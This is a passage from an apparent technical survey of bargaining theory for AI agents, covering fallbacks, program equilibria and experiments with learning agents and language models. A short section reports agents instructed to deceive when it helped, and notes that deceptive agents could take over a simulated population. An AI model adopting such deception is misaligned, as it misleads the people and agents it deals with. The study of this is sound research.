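| 60 | 20 | 75% | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| 60 | 60 | 75% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| 20 | 60 | 25% | 51.5% | 41.6% |

An option of 20 left the responder with slightly less than half, as predicted, and one of 60 raised the share to nearly 75%. The last row, where the proposer had an option of 60, fits the prediction badly. The proposer could use that option only after the responder had refused and made a counteroffer. In theory, the responder should foresee that a counteroffer would have to leave the proposer 75% of a smaller pie, and therefore settle for about 20. Responders actually got around twice that. People seem to have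 given much less weight to an option that its owner could not use right away.

The Oslo results are also of limited use for choosing between the two methods. Because both players had options, the older method predicts 50% in the first row and 75% in the second, almost the same as the principle. The 1989 experiment was designed to separate the two methods and is better evidence. Brekke and colleagues cite a later experiment, *Do people exploit their bargaining power?* (Binmore, Morgan and colleagues, 1991), as further support for the principle.

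The theory also predicts that nobody will leave. In Oslo, responders left in 26% of the games with random options and 41% of those with earned ones. Each departure wasted part of the pie. In the first round, leaving for 20 wasted 60 of the 80 units, and leaving for 60 wasted 20. In a separate part of the study, where leaving paid nothing, responders left in 6% to 9% of games. The two parts differed in other ways, but valuable options probably made failure more common.

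In that other part, each player contributed 20 or 60 units to the pie and could not take them back. These contributions were worth nothing outside the deal, so they should not have affected the split. But when players had earned what they contributed, responders who put in 20 against a proposer's 60 got only 34%, compared with 49% when both put in 20. Responders gained nothing from contributing more than the proposer. A developer that supplied most of a shared computing pool might claim a larger share even if it could not withdraw the machines, though the experiment suggests that such claims succeed only some of the time.

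### Deadlines, disconnections and rival partners

A fixed deadline gives an advantage to whoever makes the last offer. In Osborne's one-round game, the proposer takes the whole pie because the responder would otherwise get nothing. With two rounds, if delay doesn't reduce payoffs, the second proposer takes everything because it can refuse any earlier offer. Suppose A and B have a fixed number of rounds and fall back on their status quo of (3, 1). If A had the last turn, it would propose P, which gives A 7, and B would accept 3 rather than get 1. If B had the last turn, it would propose Q, perhaps with a small concession, and A would get about 3 instead of 7.

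Shrinking the pie after each round reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Suppose a pie of 10 shrinks by 10% each round and both sides get nothing if they fail to agree within ten rounds. Working backward from the last round, the player due to make the tenth offer gets about 6.6. The supply-chain experiments described earlier had the same ten-round limit, so a buyer's or seller's success there could partly reflect its place in the order. To make the split depend on the fallback rather than the order of turns, a designer could give the talks a small chance of ending after each refusal. With the status quo as the fallback, A would then get 6, whoever went first.

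The effect of a disconnection depends on whether the agents can reconnect. If they can, it only delays the talks, and the relevant payoffs are those during the delay. If they cannot, the payoffs afterward matter, possibly a great deal. Software agents can exchange many offers within a minute, so they lose little by waiting for the next one, and even a small risk of permanent disconnection could affect the bargaining more than their impatience does. The terms of an agreement would then depend partly on what each agent would do after losing contact, even if the connection never failed.

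In all these models, the risk of breakdown is the same whatever the players demand. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), each player instead chooses how tough to be, and a tougher player gets a larger share if the talks succeed but makes failure more likely. In his basic example, the players split the pie equally if they agree, but the talks fail half the time. If the risk rises more steeply with toughness, failure becomes rarer and the split stays equal. The split is equal because a player with a larger share has more to lose from a breakdown and so less reason to be tough. Unlike the standard alternating-offers game, this model can explain why fully informed players sometimes fail to agree.

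A rival partner gives an agent an outside option, but its value depends on another negotiation. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea) studies a seller who can trade with one of two buyers, one who values the good at h and one who values it at a lower amount, l. The principle predicts a price of h/2 or l, whichever is higher. Suppose A could create 10 points by adopting a protocol with B, or a smaller amount with C, and an agent who reaches no agreement gets nothing. If A and C could create 4, A would get 5 from B, the same as without C. If they could create 6, A would get 6 from B, because C would give up nearly all of the 6 to avoid being left out.

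Abreu and Manea show that this prediction can fail. If the players are very patient, any price between h/2 and h can occur in equilibrium, and some equilibria involve long delays or a sale to the wrong buyer. They recover the principle by also assuming that failed talks with one buyer do not make a later sale to that buyer much more likely relative to a sale to the other, and that the seller does not approach a buyer hoping the talks will fail.

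An alternative can even hurt its owner when information is private. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a seller who does not know how much a buyer values a good. A buyer who values it little can show this by responding slowly. If the seller can stop negotiating and sell on the open market, slow responses become a less useful signal. Buyers who value the good highly then no longer always accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller is worse off than without the option.

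## Reverting to the status quo

Carrying on as before can mean at least four things, and the choice between them changes the split. It looks like the simplest fallback because neither agent has to do anything new.

### Four meanings of the status quo

The status quo can be the agents' present behavior, their last agreement, an equilibrium of the base game, or what would have happened if the talks had never begun.

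Suppose that A and B shared their computing pool last year under a protocol worth 3 to A and 4 to B each day. When it expired, they kept up some informal courtesies, worth 3 to A and 2 to B. After they scheduled talks about a new protocol, A stopped lending B an idle machine at night so that B would be worse off if the talks failed. Their present behavior is worth 3 to A and 1 to B. If each agent did only what was best for itself that day, both would take as much capacity as they could and get nothing.

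| Meaning of "status quo" | What A and B do | Payoffs (A, B) | Nash split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present behavior | Keep up the remaining courtesies | (3, 1) | (6, 4) |
| Last agreement | Follow last year's protocol | (3, 4) | (4.5, 5.5) |
| Equilibrium of the base game | Grab capacity | (0, 0) | (5, 5) |
| No talks | Keep up all the courtesies | (3, 2) | (5.5, 4.5) |

Present behavior is easy to observe, but the parties can manipulate it. A raised its share from 5.5 to 6 by withdrawing the machine, without losing anything. Present behavior may also not last. If A makes way for B's jobs only because it expects a deal soon, it has no reason to continue once the talks have failed.

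The last agreement can serve as a fallback only if something keeps it in force, such as a law or software that neither agent can change alone. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, describe earlier models of wage talks in which a union that rejects an offer then chooses whether to work for the old wage or strike. Rejecting the offer therefore does not determine what either side gets during the dispute. Some equilibria of these models include strikes before a settlement.

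Asking what would have happened without any talks removes the reward for preparing a worse fallback and helps distinguish trade from extortion. According to *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a victim who gives in to a true threat ends up worse off than in the default, where the extorter makes no threat. But giving in looks like a gain when compared with the threat being carried out, just as an ordinary trade does. However, nobody can observe the default, so if B complained about the machine, A could reply that it had planned to stop lending it anyway.

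An equilibrium of the base game is more believable than the other three, because no agent can gain by deviating alone. Some theorists also favor it as a remedy for threats. It may be the only meaning of "status quo" available to agents with no shared past. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents in distant parts of a large universe who cannot communicate, but who take their own choices as evidence of what similar agents will choose. These agents never negotiate, so it is unclear what should count as failing to reach a compromise. Treutlein calls the Nash equilibrium a natural option. If each agent's payoff is the sum of every agent's contributions to it, then in equilibrium each agent pursues only its own values.

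Treutlein also argues against this choice. When two agents cooperate, they can leave a third agent worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In some cases, every compromise that is better for every agent than the equilibrium gives some subgroup a reason to break away.

### When the base game has several equilibria

Many base games have more than one equilibrium, in which case "the equilibrium of the base game" does not identify a single fallback. Suppose that A and B have no courtesies to rely on, and each must decide every morning whether to submit its jobs at once or wait. If only one rushes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. If both wait, some capacity stands idle and each gets 3. If both rush, the pool crashes and each gets 0. This is a version of Chicken, with rushing in place of daring. It has three equilibria, and each supports a different agreement when used as the fallback.

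| Play without a protocol | Fallback payoffs (A, B) | Nash split |
|---|---|---|
| A rushes, B waits | (6, 2) | (7, 3) |
| B rushes, A waits | (2, 6) | (3, 7) |
| Each rushes with probability 3/5 | (2.4, 2.4) | (5, 5) |

A's favorite equilibrium supports protocol P, and B's favorite supports Q. Knowing the base game's rules and payoffs therefore does not help the agents choose between the protocols, because they can disagree about the fallback in the same way.

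If A expects the fallback to be (6, 2) and B expects it to be (2, 6), each refuses any deal that gives it less than 6. Their minimum demands add up to 12, but only 10 points are available, so no agreement looks better than the fallback to both. The talks fail, both agents rush, and both get nothing.

Milder optimism does less harm. An agent that thinks the other will wait with probability q values rushing at 6q, so it turns down a coin toss between P and Q, worth 5, only if q is above 5/6. Suppose both agents put q at 0.7. Each then expects 4.2 from the fallback, which is too high, since both would rush and get 0. But they can still make a deal, because 4.2 is less than the 5 each would get from the coin toss.

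The agents may be able to infer from past conduct which equilibrium to expect. If A has rushed and B has waited every morning for a year, both will probably expect the same tomorrow. Even so, B has a reason to insist that it will stop waiting if the talks fail. A cannot easily check this, because it has seen only how B behaved before the talks.

An agent's limitations can also determine the fallback outcome. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* gives the example of a driver in Chicken whose car has no steering wheel. Any sensible opponent swerves, so the driver does well, and might do worse if the car could be steered. Similarly, if A's software could submit jobs only at opening time, B would do best to wait. The only equilibrium would be (6, 2), and A could claim 7. A could lose up to 4 points by upgrading the software.

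Agents that can make binding commitments could create such limitations on purpose. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that several parties could lock in incompatible demands this way, although other commitments can help both sides whichever equilibrium they would have played.

### Bargaining while the base game continues

A and B keep using the pool while they negotiate, so they play the base game between offers. Busch and Wen added this feature to the alternating-offers model. In their version, two players bargain over how to divide a surplus that arrives every period. An accepted offer fixes the division forever. After a refusal, they play the base game once and collect their payoffs before the next offer. Both players are fully informed and equally patient, and each sees everything the other does. An agreement always gives them at least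 as much in total as the base game.

If the players are bound to a fixed plan for the base game after each refusal, the bargaining has only one equilibrium outcome, and they agree at once. Every equilibrium of the base game therefore supports its own agreement. Let T be the surplus per period, δ the discount factor, and u1 and u2 the payoffs in the base-game equilibrium. If A makes the first offer, it gets

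(T + δu1 − u2) / (1 + δ).

As δ approaches 1, this becomes (T + u1 − u2)/2, which is the split formula with the base-game equilibrium as the disagreement point. Rational bargaining can therefore produce any of the three splits in the Chicken example.

Busch and Wen use a prisoner's dilemma to show that even a base game with a single equilibrium can lead to many agreements. With their payoffs multiplied by ten, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator loses 2. Suppose A and B play this game each day they have no agreement, and an agreement would give them 10 points a day to divide. If they are patient and defect after every refusal, they split the 10 points equally.

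In another equilibrium, A gets only about 3. It works as follows:

1. If A refuses an offer, both agents defect that day and get 0.
2. If B refuses an offer, B defects and A cooperates, so B gets 6 and A loses 2.
3. B's next offer includes just enough extra to make up for A's loss, so A has no reason to defect.
4. If B departs from this plan, both switch to the equilibrium with the equal split, which is worse for B.

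Refusing an offer now gains B a net 4 points for the day, the 6 it collects minus the 2 it owes A, and gains A nothing. The result is the same as with a fixed disagreement point of (0, 4), for which the split formula gives A 3 and B 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, A keeps 3.16 when it makes the first offer, compared with 5.26 if both defect after every refusal. Swapping the agents' roles in this plan gives A about 7, and patient agents can reach any split in between.

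How far the split can move depends on how much compensation one agent can offer the other for cooperating. The best fallback that B can secure is the largest value, across all outcomes of the base game, of B's payoff minus what A could gain by acting differently. In this example, it is 4. Busch and Wen also give a prisoner's dilemma in which compensation doesn't work. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection have the same payoffs as before, but a lone defector gets 9 and a lone cooperator loses 11. To exploit A for a day, B would have to give A 11 points of compensation in return for a payoff of 9. To keep both agents cooperating, B would have to give 5 in return for a payoff of 4. Neither is worthwhile, so the agents always defect after a refusal, and the bargaining has only one outcome.

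When several agreements are possible, the agents may delay reaching one. In the version where A can end up with as little as 3, the agents might cooperate informally for 4 each and never adopt a protocol worth 5 each. If A proposed an equal split, B would take the offer as a signal to switch to the equilibrium that gives B about 7, and would refuse. B faces the same problem if it makes the proposal. The agents might also defect against each other for a long time before settling on an equal split. Each would accept this as long as the eventual deal, discounted for the wait, was worth more than about 3. With a discount factor of 0.99, that allows about 50 rounds of mutual defection. In both cases, each agent is responding correctly to how it expects the other to react, and neither is hiding anything.

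This problem shrinks as the agreement becomes more valuable. If the protocol produced 100 points a day instead of 10, with the same base game, A's share could still vary by only 4 points, from 48 to 52, and delay could waste at most about 4% of the value. The uncertainty matters most when a protocol would only modestly improve on what the agents can get without one.

Houba and Wen (2007), in *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, allow one player to be more patient than the other and find that delay is then not always wasteful. The impatient player can take more during the dispute and the patient one more under the eventual agreement, which may suit both better than any immediate deal. *Repeated Games with Contracts* summarizes work by Lee and Sabourian (2007), who take the complexity of the players' strategies into account and find that even adding a cost of bargaining could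 drastically change which equilibria survive.

Restricting how agents may respond to a failure can narrow the possibilities. Miller and Watson (2013), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, assume that what players do after a disagreement does not depend on how the talks broke down. This assumption would exclude the plan that leaves A with 3, because in that plan A cooperates if B has refused an offer but defects if A has refused one. With two further conditions on what players can communicate, all the equilibria in Miller and Watson's model are equally good for the players as a group. But the best conduct under an agreement generally requires the players to do worse under disagreement than they could, so a status quo that satisfies their assumption may still be worse than necessary. A developer could program an agent to ignore who refused whose offer, but this would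 help only if the other side expected the agent to do so.

### What language models do without an agreement

*CoopEval* offers some evidence on how language models behave with and without an agreement. Its six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. These are no longer leading models. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game between an investor and a business, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other. Each game has a single equilibrium, in which everyone defects, so players who revert to the base game have only that equilibrium to fall back on.

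In the version with payment contracts, the players voted for every proposal they approved of, and the one with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each player then chose whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed. In the version with mediators, the players used the same kind of vote to choose a program that would act for anyone who delegated to it. The program's action depended on how many players delegated.

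The table gives average scores, where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that scored well became more common over time.

| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
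| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models usually agreed. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. All players then signed the winning contract even more often.

*CoopEval* does not report separate figures for play after a rejected contract. The closest evidence comes from the games without a mechanism, where the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it defected in about 80% of cases. A rejected contract leaves the players in the same base game, so the newer models would probably defect there too. They might also react to the rejection itself, which does not occur in the games without a mechanism.

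Even with contracts available, rejecting the contract and defecting is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects someone else to refuse gains nothing by signing. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone signs and cooperates. The proof that it exists depends on the fallback, because players sign to avoid returning to mutual defection. The high acceptance rates suggest that the models usually expected one another to sign, but a group whose members expected refusals could rationally reject the same contract.

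The voting procedure probably made agreement easier. Tewolde cautions in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the success of contracts and mediators may depend on the vote. It reduced the proposals to one before the players decided whether to sign, so they did not have to bargain over which contract to adopt. Without it, similar proposals could have left them with a severe coordination problem. The results are therefore better evidence that models will accept a good protocol than that they can settle a dispute between two protocols.

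An agent that signs contracts too readily can end up worse off than under the status quo. With contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 on average, more than full cooperation would have given it, because it collected payments from other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.56. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if everyone defects, though the margin of error was large and this may have been chance.

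*CoopEval* also includes one game with more than one equilibrium, the stag hunt, as a separate check. Two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but a hunter who goes for stag alone does badly, so both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. Without a mechanism, the models averaged 3.67 points out of a possible 5. Contracts, the most effective mechanism in the four dilemmas, helped least here, raising the average only to 4.33, compared with 4.71 for mediators, 4.79 for repeated play and about 4.9 for the two reputation systems. GPT-4o and Qwen3 did especially badly with contracts, possibly because contracts made a simple problem more complicated. Both players in a stag hunt prefer the same equilibrium. *CoopEval* has no game like Chicken, in which each player prefers a different one, so it remains unclear how these models would handle a dispute over the status quo itself.

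Models can also struggle when the fallback is clear but the value of the agreement is not. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann et al., 2026), pairs of models negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out, with uncertain prices, spoilage and delivery losses. If they did not agree, the game ended. In one setting with high uncertainty, only three of nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides, and a simple negotiating rule did better. Nothing enforced the contracts, and models broke them in 16% to 90% of episodes. Agents that break their agreement may end up back in the base game even though the talks succeeded.

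## Reverting to unconditional defection

If A and B defect after failed talks, they give up courtesies worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and both get 0. Agents may still want this worse fallback, because the fear of it can hold them to an agreement.

### A fallback written into the program

The simplest example is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. The economist Preston McAfee described the idea in 1984 and J. V. Howard did so again in 1988, before Tennenholtz made it precise. It works because a computer can both run a program and compare its text with another program's. Suppose both players submit this program. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a player who switched from cooperating to defecting would get 5 instead of 3, because the other would still cooperate. Here a player can switch only by submitting a different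 text, which makes the other program defect and leaves the player who switched with at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair forms what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The fallback never runs as long as both players submit the same program, so the threat of defection does not reduce their payoffs.

However, any difference in text triggers the fallback, so the program would defect even against one that always cooperates. Two programs written to cooperate would defect against each other if they differed only in a variable name, because neither checks what the other would do.

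The texts may also differ because the developers want different things. Suppose A's program follows protocol P if the texts match, B's follows protocol Q if they match, and both defect otherwise. Each agent gets 0, although it would have got 3 even under the protocol it likes less. Either developer would have done better to copy the other's program, so this pair is not an equilibrium. It arises because the developers guessed wrong about what the other would submit, and they cannot correct this once the programs run.

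Some ways of recognizing a partner are less fragile. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple who each hire a lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive toward everyone else. The lawyers need to know only each other's type, so small differences between them don't matter. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that cooperate if they find a proof, within a length limit, that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defect. Two such programs cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though each one's cooperation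 depends on proving the other's.

Language models could also read the code and judge it by what it does. In the code-reading test described earlier, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also replaced every name in the 239 strategies with a meaningless string, and o4-mini's accuracy fell only from 88% to 84%. Renaming a variable would rarely fool such a model, but the model would still misjudge about one strategy in six, and misjudging a partner could trigger the fallback by mistake.

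All these methods depend on how much each side can see of the other. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues found that programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) derives a threshold for agents that learn by adjusting numerical parameters. With the payoffs above, selfish learners start to move toward cooperation only if each one's behavior responds to the other's parameter more than 3/7 as strongly as to its own.

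Better recognition would prevent accidental defection between two developers who want the same protocol, but it would not settle whether A and B should adopt P or Q.

### Defecting for gain and defecting to punish

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is a player's best action whatever the other player does, and it also holds the other player to a payoff of at most 1. In other games, an agent may have to choose between helping itself and hurting the other side.

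Suppose each player can also lock the shared machine for the day, which leaves both with 0 whatever the other does. A player who cares only about its own payoff will never prefer locking the machine to defecting, but one who wants to punish the other as severely as possible will lock it.

A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that others can force on it when it responds as well as possible. (Tennenholtz calls this the "threat point", a term with a different meaning in bargaining theory.) It is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 with the option to lock the machine. No threat can make a player accept an agreement worth less than its minimax payoff, because the player can get at least that much by refusing.

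Minimax punishment can sustain agreements that ordinary defection cannot. A player might accept an agreement worth 0.5 if the alternative is a locked machine, but would refuse it if the alternative were mutual defection, worth 1. Harsher punishment also makes misunderstandings more harmful. If two programs meant to cooperate fail to match and both lock the machine, each player gets 0 instead of 1.

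When both sides punish at the same time, they can end up with less than their minimax payoffs. In the version of Chicken where A and B choose each morning whether to rush or wait, either can hold the other to a payoff of 2 by rushing, but if both rush, both get 0.

### Folk theorems and the choice of agreement

A folk theorem shows that the threat of punishment can sustain almost any agreement. In a repeated game, the punishment comes in later rounds. Programs that read each other can punish in the same round, so the result also holds for games played only once.

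Tennenholtz's version uses a longer program that any number of players can submit. It specifies what each player does if all the programs match, and how the others hold a player to its minimax payoff if that player's program differs. A player who deviates alone gets at most its minimax payoff, so any outcome that gives every player at least that much can be a program equilibrium, provided the players can reach it by acting or randomizing independently. In a two-player game, if the players submit different versions, each program treats the other player as the deviator and punishes it.

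Kalai and colleagues extend the result to agreements that need a shared lottery. In one of their games, each player can fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, both get 0. A fair lottery over who gives way gives each player 5 on average. If the programs instead randomized independently, with the same probability of fighting, each player would average at most about 3.1, because sometimes both would fight or both would give way.

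To run a joint lottery, each player submits a proposed agreement, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the proposals match, the system adds the two numbers and uses the digits after the decimal point to draw the outcome. As long as one player picks its number at random, the other cannot influence the draw. If the proposals differ, the players play their fallback actions. In this game both would fight, so a player who departs from the agreement gets at most 2 instead of 5.

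By the theorem, A and B can sustain P, Q or any lottery between them by threatening (0, 0). They can also sustain a wasteful protocol worth (1, 1) this way, because each agent would lose by abandoning it alone. Never cooperating is an equilibrium too, since defecting is a best response to a program that always defects. The threat gives the agents a reason to keep an agreement they both expect, but it doesn't determine which agreement they should expect.

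Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They imagine a real estate office with many contracts, where a contract takes effect only if the buyer and seller both sign it. They doubt that the two would choose the same contract without talking, but think that even non-binding talk would probably be enough. This is plausible when the parties only need to coordinate, but if they prefer different contracts, they have to bargain, and the bargaining can fail.

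Later researchers have tried to narrow the possibilities. Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, proves that a suitable commitment procedure can always achieve an efficient outcome. That would help A and B avoid (1, 1), but it wouldn't settle the choice between P and Q, since both are efficient. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, obtain a definite division of the gains by assuming that each player might behave in some fixed way regardless of its interests.

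### Would the agents keep defecting?

A and B meet every day, so they can negotiate again after a failure, whereas a program that runs once carries out its fallback before anyone can reconsider. If their talks fail on Monday and both defect, neither can gain on Tuesday by cooperating alone, but both would gain by reaching an agreement.

The prospect of new talks weakens the threat of defection. Suppose A turns down a coin toss worth 5 a day because it hopes for a deal worth 6. If defection would last forever, A risks losing 5 every day. If talks are sure to reopen after one day of defection, A risks losing 5 only once, and the better deal would make up for this in five days. B can reason the same way, so both sides may hold out if they expect to abandon the threat. Renegotiation programs have this second attempt built in, since they look for an improvement before they default.

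Still, agents may continue to hurt themselves while they disagree. In an early draft of *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, Miller and Watson point to strikes and lockouts, in which workers and firms destroy value they could have shared. They conclude that a theory of agreement must also explain what people do when they disagree.

In *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, Miller and Watson (2023) call the axiom about failed talks introduced above "no-fault disagreement". It requires the players to behave the same way after a breakdown regardless of who made the last offer, what it contained, and what payments they made in that round. Their behavior may still depend on what happened before the talks, such as whether one of them broke an earlier agreement.

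By contrast, a fallback that punishes whoever refused might give (0, 4) if A turned down the last offer and (4, 0) if B did. If B makes the offer, it can propose Q, and A will accept 3 rather than get 0. If A makes the offer, it can propose P, and B will accept for the same reason. The proposer gets 7 either way, so the agents would compete to make the offer. If A turned down Q and B turned down P, they could also argue about who was at fault, each accusing the other of rejecting a reasonable deal.

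If the fallback punishes the proposer and rewards the player who refuses, a player may refuse a mutually beneficial deal to collect the reward, so neither has much reason to propose one. Miller and Watson prove that if such fallbacks are possible, every payoff the players could reach without bargaining remains possible with it, even if they always carry out the credible agreements they make. Under the no-fault axiom, by contrast, a player cannot improve its fallback by making or refusing a particular offer. Each negotiation then has a single disagreement point, and the players divide the gain over it in proportion to their bargaining power.

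Unconditional defection satisfies the no-fault axiom because it does not depend on who refused. But it does not depend on past behavior either, which can make cooperation impossible between agents who enforce their own agreements. Miller and Watson show this with a firm and a worker who can negotiate over pay in every period, with no court to enforce the result. If failed talks always mean no work and no pay for that period, every negotiation starts from the same disagreement point and leads to the same deal, however hard the worker worked before. The worker therefore has no reason to make an effort, and the two produce nothing.

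The firm and the worker can do better if the fallback depends on the worker's record. If negotiation breaks down after a period of good work, the worker can take one period off and stay in good standing. If it breaks down after a period of shirking, the worker must work one period without pay to regain good standing. With equal bargaining power and a discount factor of 0.9, a worker in good standing can expect an average of 2.25 a period, while one who has just shirked can expect 0. This difference gives the worker enough incentive to do work worth a combined 4.5 a period to the two parties. That is half of the 9 they could reach if bargaining power played no role, because the firm's bargaining power limits how much of the gain can reward the worker.

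In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, too, the most useful fallback in Miller and Watson's draft is for one player to defect while the other cooperates, rather than for both to defect. The player this favors can negotiate a better deal.

If A and B can bind themselves to P or Q, through software or a court, they do not need later negotiations to reward past cooperation. Unconditional defection can then be their fallback without undermining the protocol, though both would still want to renegotiate if the talks failed.

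### Learning agents with different norms

Agents that reach no explicit agreement may also have different ideas of what cooperation requires. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied this with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. The researchers trained the agents in pairs and then matched agents from different pairs, as might happen if two companies developed their agents separately.

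Two of the four games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins of their own or the other player's color. A player gains 1 for taking any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of its color. What counts as cooperation is fairly clear in both games. The other two games have several cooperative outcomes that favor the players differently. In one, the players get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. The total is larger when both choose B, but the payoffs are equal when both choose S.

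One of the learning methods, a form of tit for tat, let the researchers choose what each agent treated as cooperation. Some agents aimed for the largest total payoff, and others also tried to limit inequality. Each agent learned a cooperative policy and a punishment policy, and in some games it switched to punishment when its partner seemed to defect. In the original method, agents punished by acting selfishly, but Stastny and colleagues had them minimize the partner's payoff instead.

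In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from different pairs usually cooperated. In the other two games, agents from different pairs did slightly worse than agents trained together when they had the same aim, and much worse when their aims differed. The table shows the scores of the tit-for-tat agents in a version of the Coin Game where one player benefits more from cooperation. A score of 1 is the best result by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation failed completely. The third kind of agent accepted either standard.

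| First player | Second player: largest total | Second player: limit inequality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Limit inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the first player aimed for the largest total and the second wanted to limit inequality, cooperation almost disappeared. With the aims swapped, the score was 0.92. The results probably differ because the two roles are unequal. A less favored player who wants more equality takes extra coins, and a partner who aims for the largest total treats this as defection. If the favored player wants equality instead, neither player does anything that looks like defection.

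Agents also failed without punishing each other. In the game with choices B and S, they did not interpret a different choice as defection, but they had no way to adjust to it, so they kept choosing differently and getting nothing.

The agents that accepted either standard first checked whether their partner was following the other one. If so, they chose a standard again at random, and they punished only behavior that fit neither standard. When such an agent replaced the first player in the worst pairing, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.91. But a flexible agent ends up following whatever standard a stubborn partner insists on, so developers who expect flexible partners have a reason to build stubborn agents.

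Stastny and colleagues also prove that, in a broad class of repeated games, agents who follow different standards can end up with no more than their minimax payoffs, even if each standard is part of an equilibrium. Each agent eventually sees the other depart from its standard and switches to punishment permanently. From then on they are in the same situation as A and B when both rush every morning.

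The agents were small neural networks that could not explain what they were trying to do, and the harsh punishment policy probably made some of the failures worse. The experiments therefore show that norms can clash in this way, but not how often today's agents would fail to resolve such a clash.

### Language models that write programs

In each round of an experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, two agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played ten turns of the prisoner's dilemma or the Coin Game. Before writing a new program, each agent could read the one its opponent had used in the previous round. The programs could also read each other's code while they ran. The researchers told some agents simply to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive when it helped. Each combination played ten rounds, and the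 researchers repeated this ten times.

The programs read their opponents' code much less after the first round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved toward simple versions of tit for tat, which respond to an opponent's moves and ignore its code. The agents still reacted to each other's programs between rounds. GPT-4o classified the programs and judged that only 9.9% of those written after the first round showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

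When they could learn, these agents did not settle on a policy of defecting against unfamiliar programs. A fallback that responds to the other program's past moves suits repeated play better, because two different programs can still cooperate and can often recover after a defection. It is of little use to agents that meet only once, because they have no past moves to respond to.

All three kinds of agent scored best against cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the other two kinds. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which successful types became more common. Agents that maximized their payoff took over in the Coin Game. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix.

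The study used only one model to write the programs, and its training data probably included a great deal about tit for tat. Neither game made the agents choose between protocols that favored different sides, so the results do not show whether a language model that preferred P and one that preferred Q would mistake each other's programs for attempts at exploitation.

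## Choosing a fallback as a threat

An agent can also choose its fallback to influence the talks. Under the split formula, an agent's share rises whenever its choice of fallback would hurt the other side more than itself. B could therefore gain by committing itself, if talks fail, to an action it would rather not take. Nash extended his theory of bargaining to cover such threats in 1953.

### Nash's two stages

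In Nash's model, each player first commits independently to a fallback, which is an action in a base game or a lottery over several actions. The two fallbacks together determine the disagreement point. The players then bargain and reach the Nash bargaining solution for that disagreement point. Both can foresee this, so each picks the fallback that brings it the best deal, given the other's fallback. The resulting disagreement point is called the threat point.

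Nash modeled the second stage as a demand game, like the one in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiments. In its simplest form, this game has too many equilibria, because each player does best to demand whatever the other leaves. Binmore and colleagues explain that Nash solved this by making the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Asking for a little more then adds a little risk of failure. The added risk is the same whichever player asks, but the player with the larger gain over its fallback has more to lose. Both are content with their demands only when their gains are equal. As the uncertainty shrinks, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

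Suppose A and B each commit, before the talks, to either continue or withdraw their current courtesies if the talks fail. In this version of the example, A loses a point by withdrawing, whatever B does. B also loses a point by withdrawing, unless A withdraws too.

| Fallbacks | Disagreement point (A, B) | Deal |
|---|---|---|
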